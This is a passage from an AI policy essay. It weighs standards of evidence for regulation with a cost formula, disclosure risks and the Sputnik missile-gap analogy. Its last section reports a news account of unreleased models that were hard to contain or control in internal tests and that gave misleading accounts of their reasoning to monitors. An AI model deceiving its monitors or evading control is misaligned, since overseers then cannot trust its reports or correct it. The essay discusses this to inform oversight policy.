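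*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responds to the wider call for evidence-based policy by warning that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for them to volunteer it may reward them for withholding it.

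The two papers have more in common than their titles suggest, since both recommend rules that bring out evidence. They differ on whether to adopt burdensome rules, such as bans or licences, against dangers that nobody has observed yet. Casper and colleagues are right that waiting has drawbacks, but a rule based on a guess may restrict the wrong thing, as a limit on perplexity might.

The crux is how soon the harm could arrive. Take the earlier example, in which a danger has a 15% chance of being real, would cause a loss of 100, and can be prevented for 10. A conclusive study would cost 1 and take a year. If the danger is real, let h be the chance that the harm arrives before the study ends. The expected cost of waiting for the study is

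1 + 0.15 × (100h + 10(1 − h)).

If h is 20%, waiting costs 5.2, which is better than paying 10 for the precaution now. If h is 80%, waiting costs 13.3 and the government should act at once. The two choices cost the same when h is about 56%. Two ministers could agree about the danger and the evidence but still disagree about the law because one expects AI to improve faster. Passing a law after the study takes more time, which raises h.

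A duty to report test results costs much less than a ban. If it cost 1% of the loss and prevented that loss entirely, it would be worth imposing at any probability above 1%. Hardly anyone in this dispute puts the probability lower than that.

### What a convincing demonstration can cost

A demonstration that proves a danger may also show someone how to cause it. The university researchers withheld GM's name and some technical details for this reason. Disclosure also puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. A company has less reason to accept that disadvantage if it expects its rivals to stay silent.

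False alarms do less damage when the response is limited and easy to reverse. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments because they feared dangers, most of which never appeared. The pause did little harm to biology, and the American government relaxed its guidelines within a few years.

A demonstration can also start a race. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Many other Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have a large force of missiles able to reach the United States. They were right that the rocket could serve as a missile, but one launch could not show how many the Soviet Union would build. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence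 estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States had. By then Kennedy had sped up American missile programmes. The alarm also did some good, since it led Congress to pay for science teaching and a civilian space agency.

An official who learns that a rival country's AI can break into well-defended networks may decide, as the Americans did, to build a more powerful one. Warnings that people could lose control of AI are less likely to have this effect, because the country that builds the system would be in danger too. But the same demonstration often supports both warnings, and the person who gives it cannot choose which one the audience acts on.

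### Employees' warnings about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had given misleading accounts of their reasoning to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

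An unreleased Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders have little reason to doubt that such models are capable. But they cannot check what the sources said about control, because the models and test results are secret and the sources are anonymous. Two dozen sources are more convincing than one, but colleagues who have seen the same tests and discussed them with each other may all have made the same mistake. Employees who own shares in their company would lose money if it could not sell its best model, which is mild evidence that they are sincere. In their responses, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

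A legislator can act without first deciding whether the employees are right. The legislator could ask the embedded assessors one narrow question, such as how often the strongest model misreports its reasoning in a fixed set of tests, and ask both companies to let the assessors publish the number. A refusal would also be informative, although companies keep results secret for commercial reasons too.
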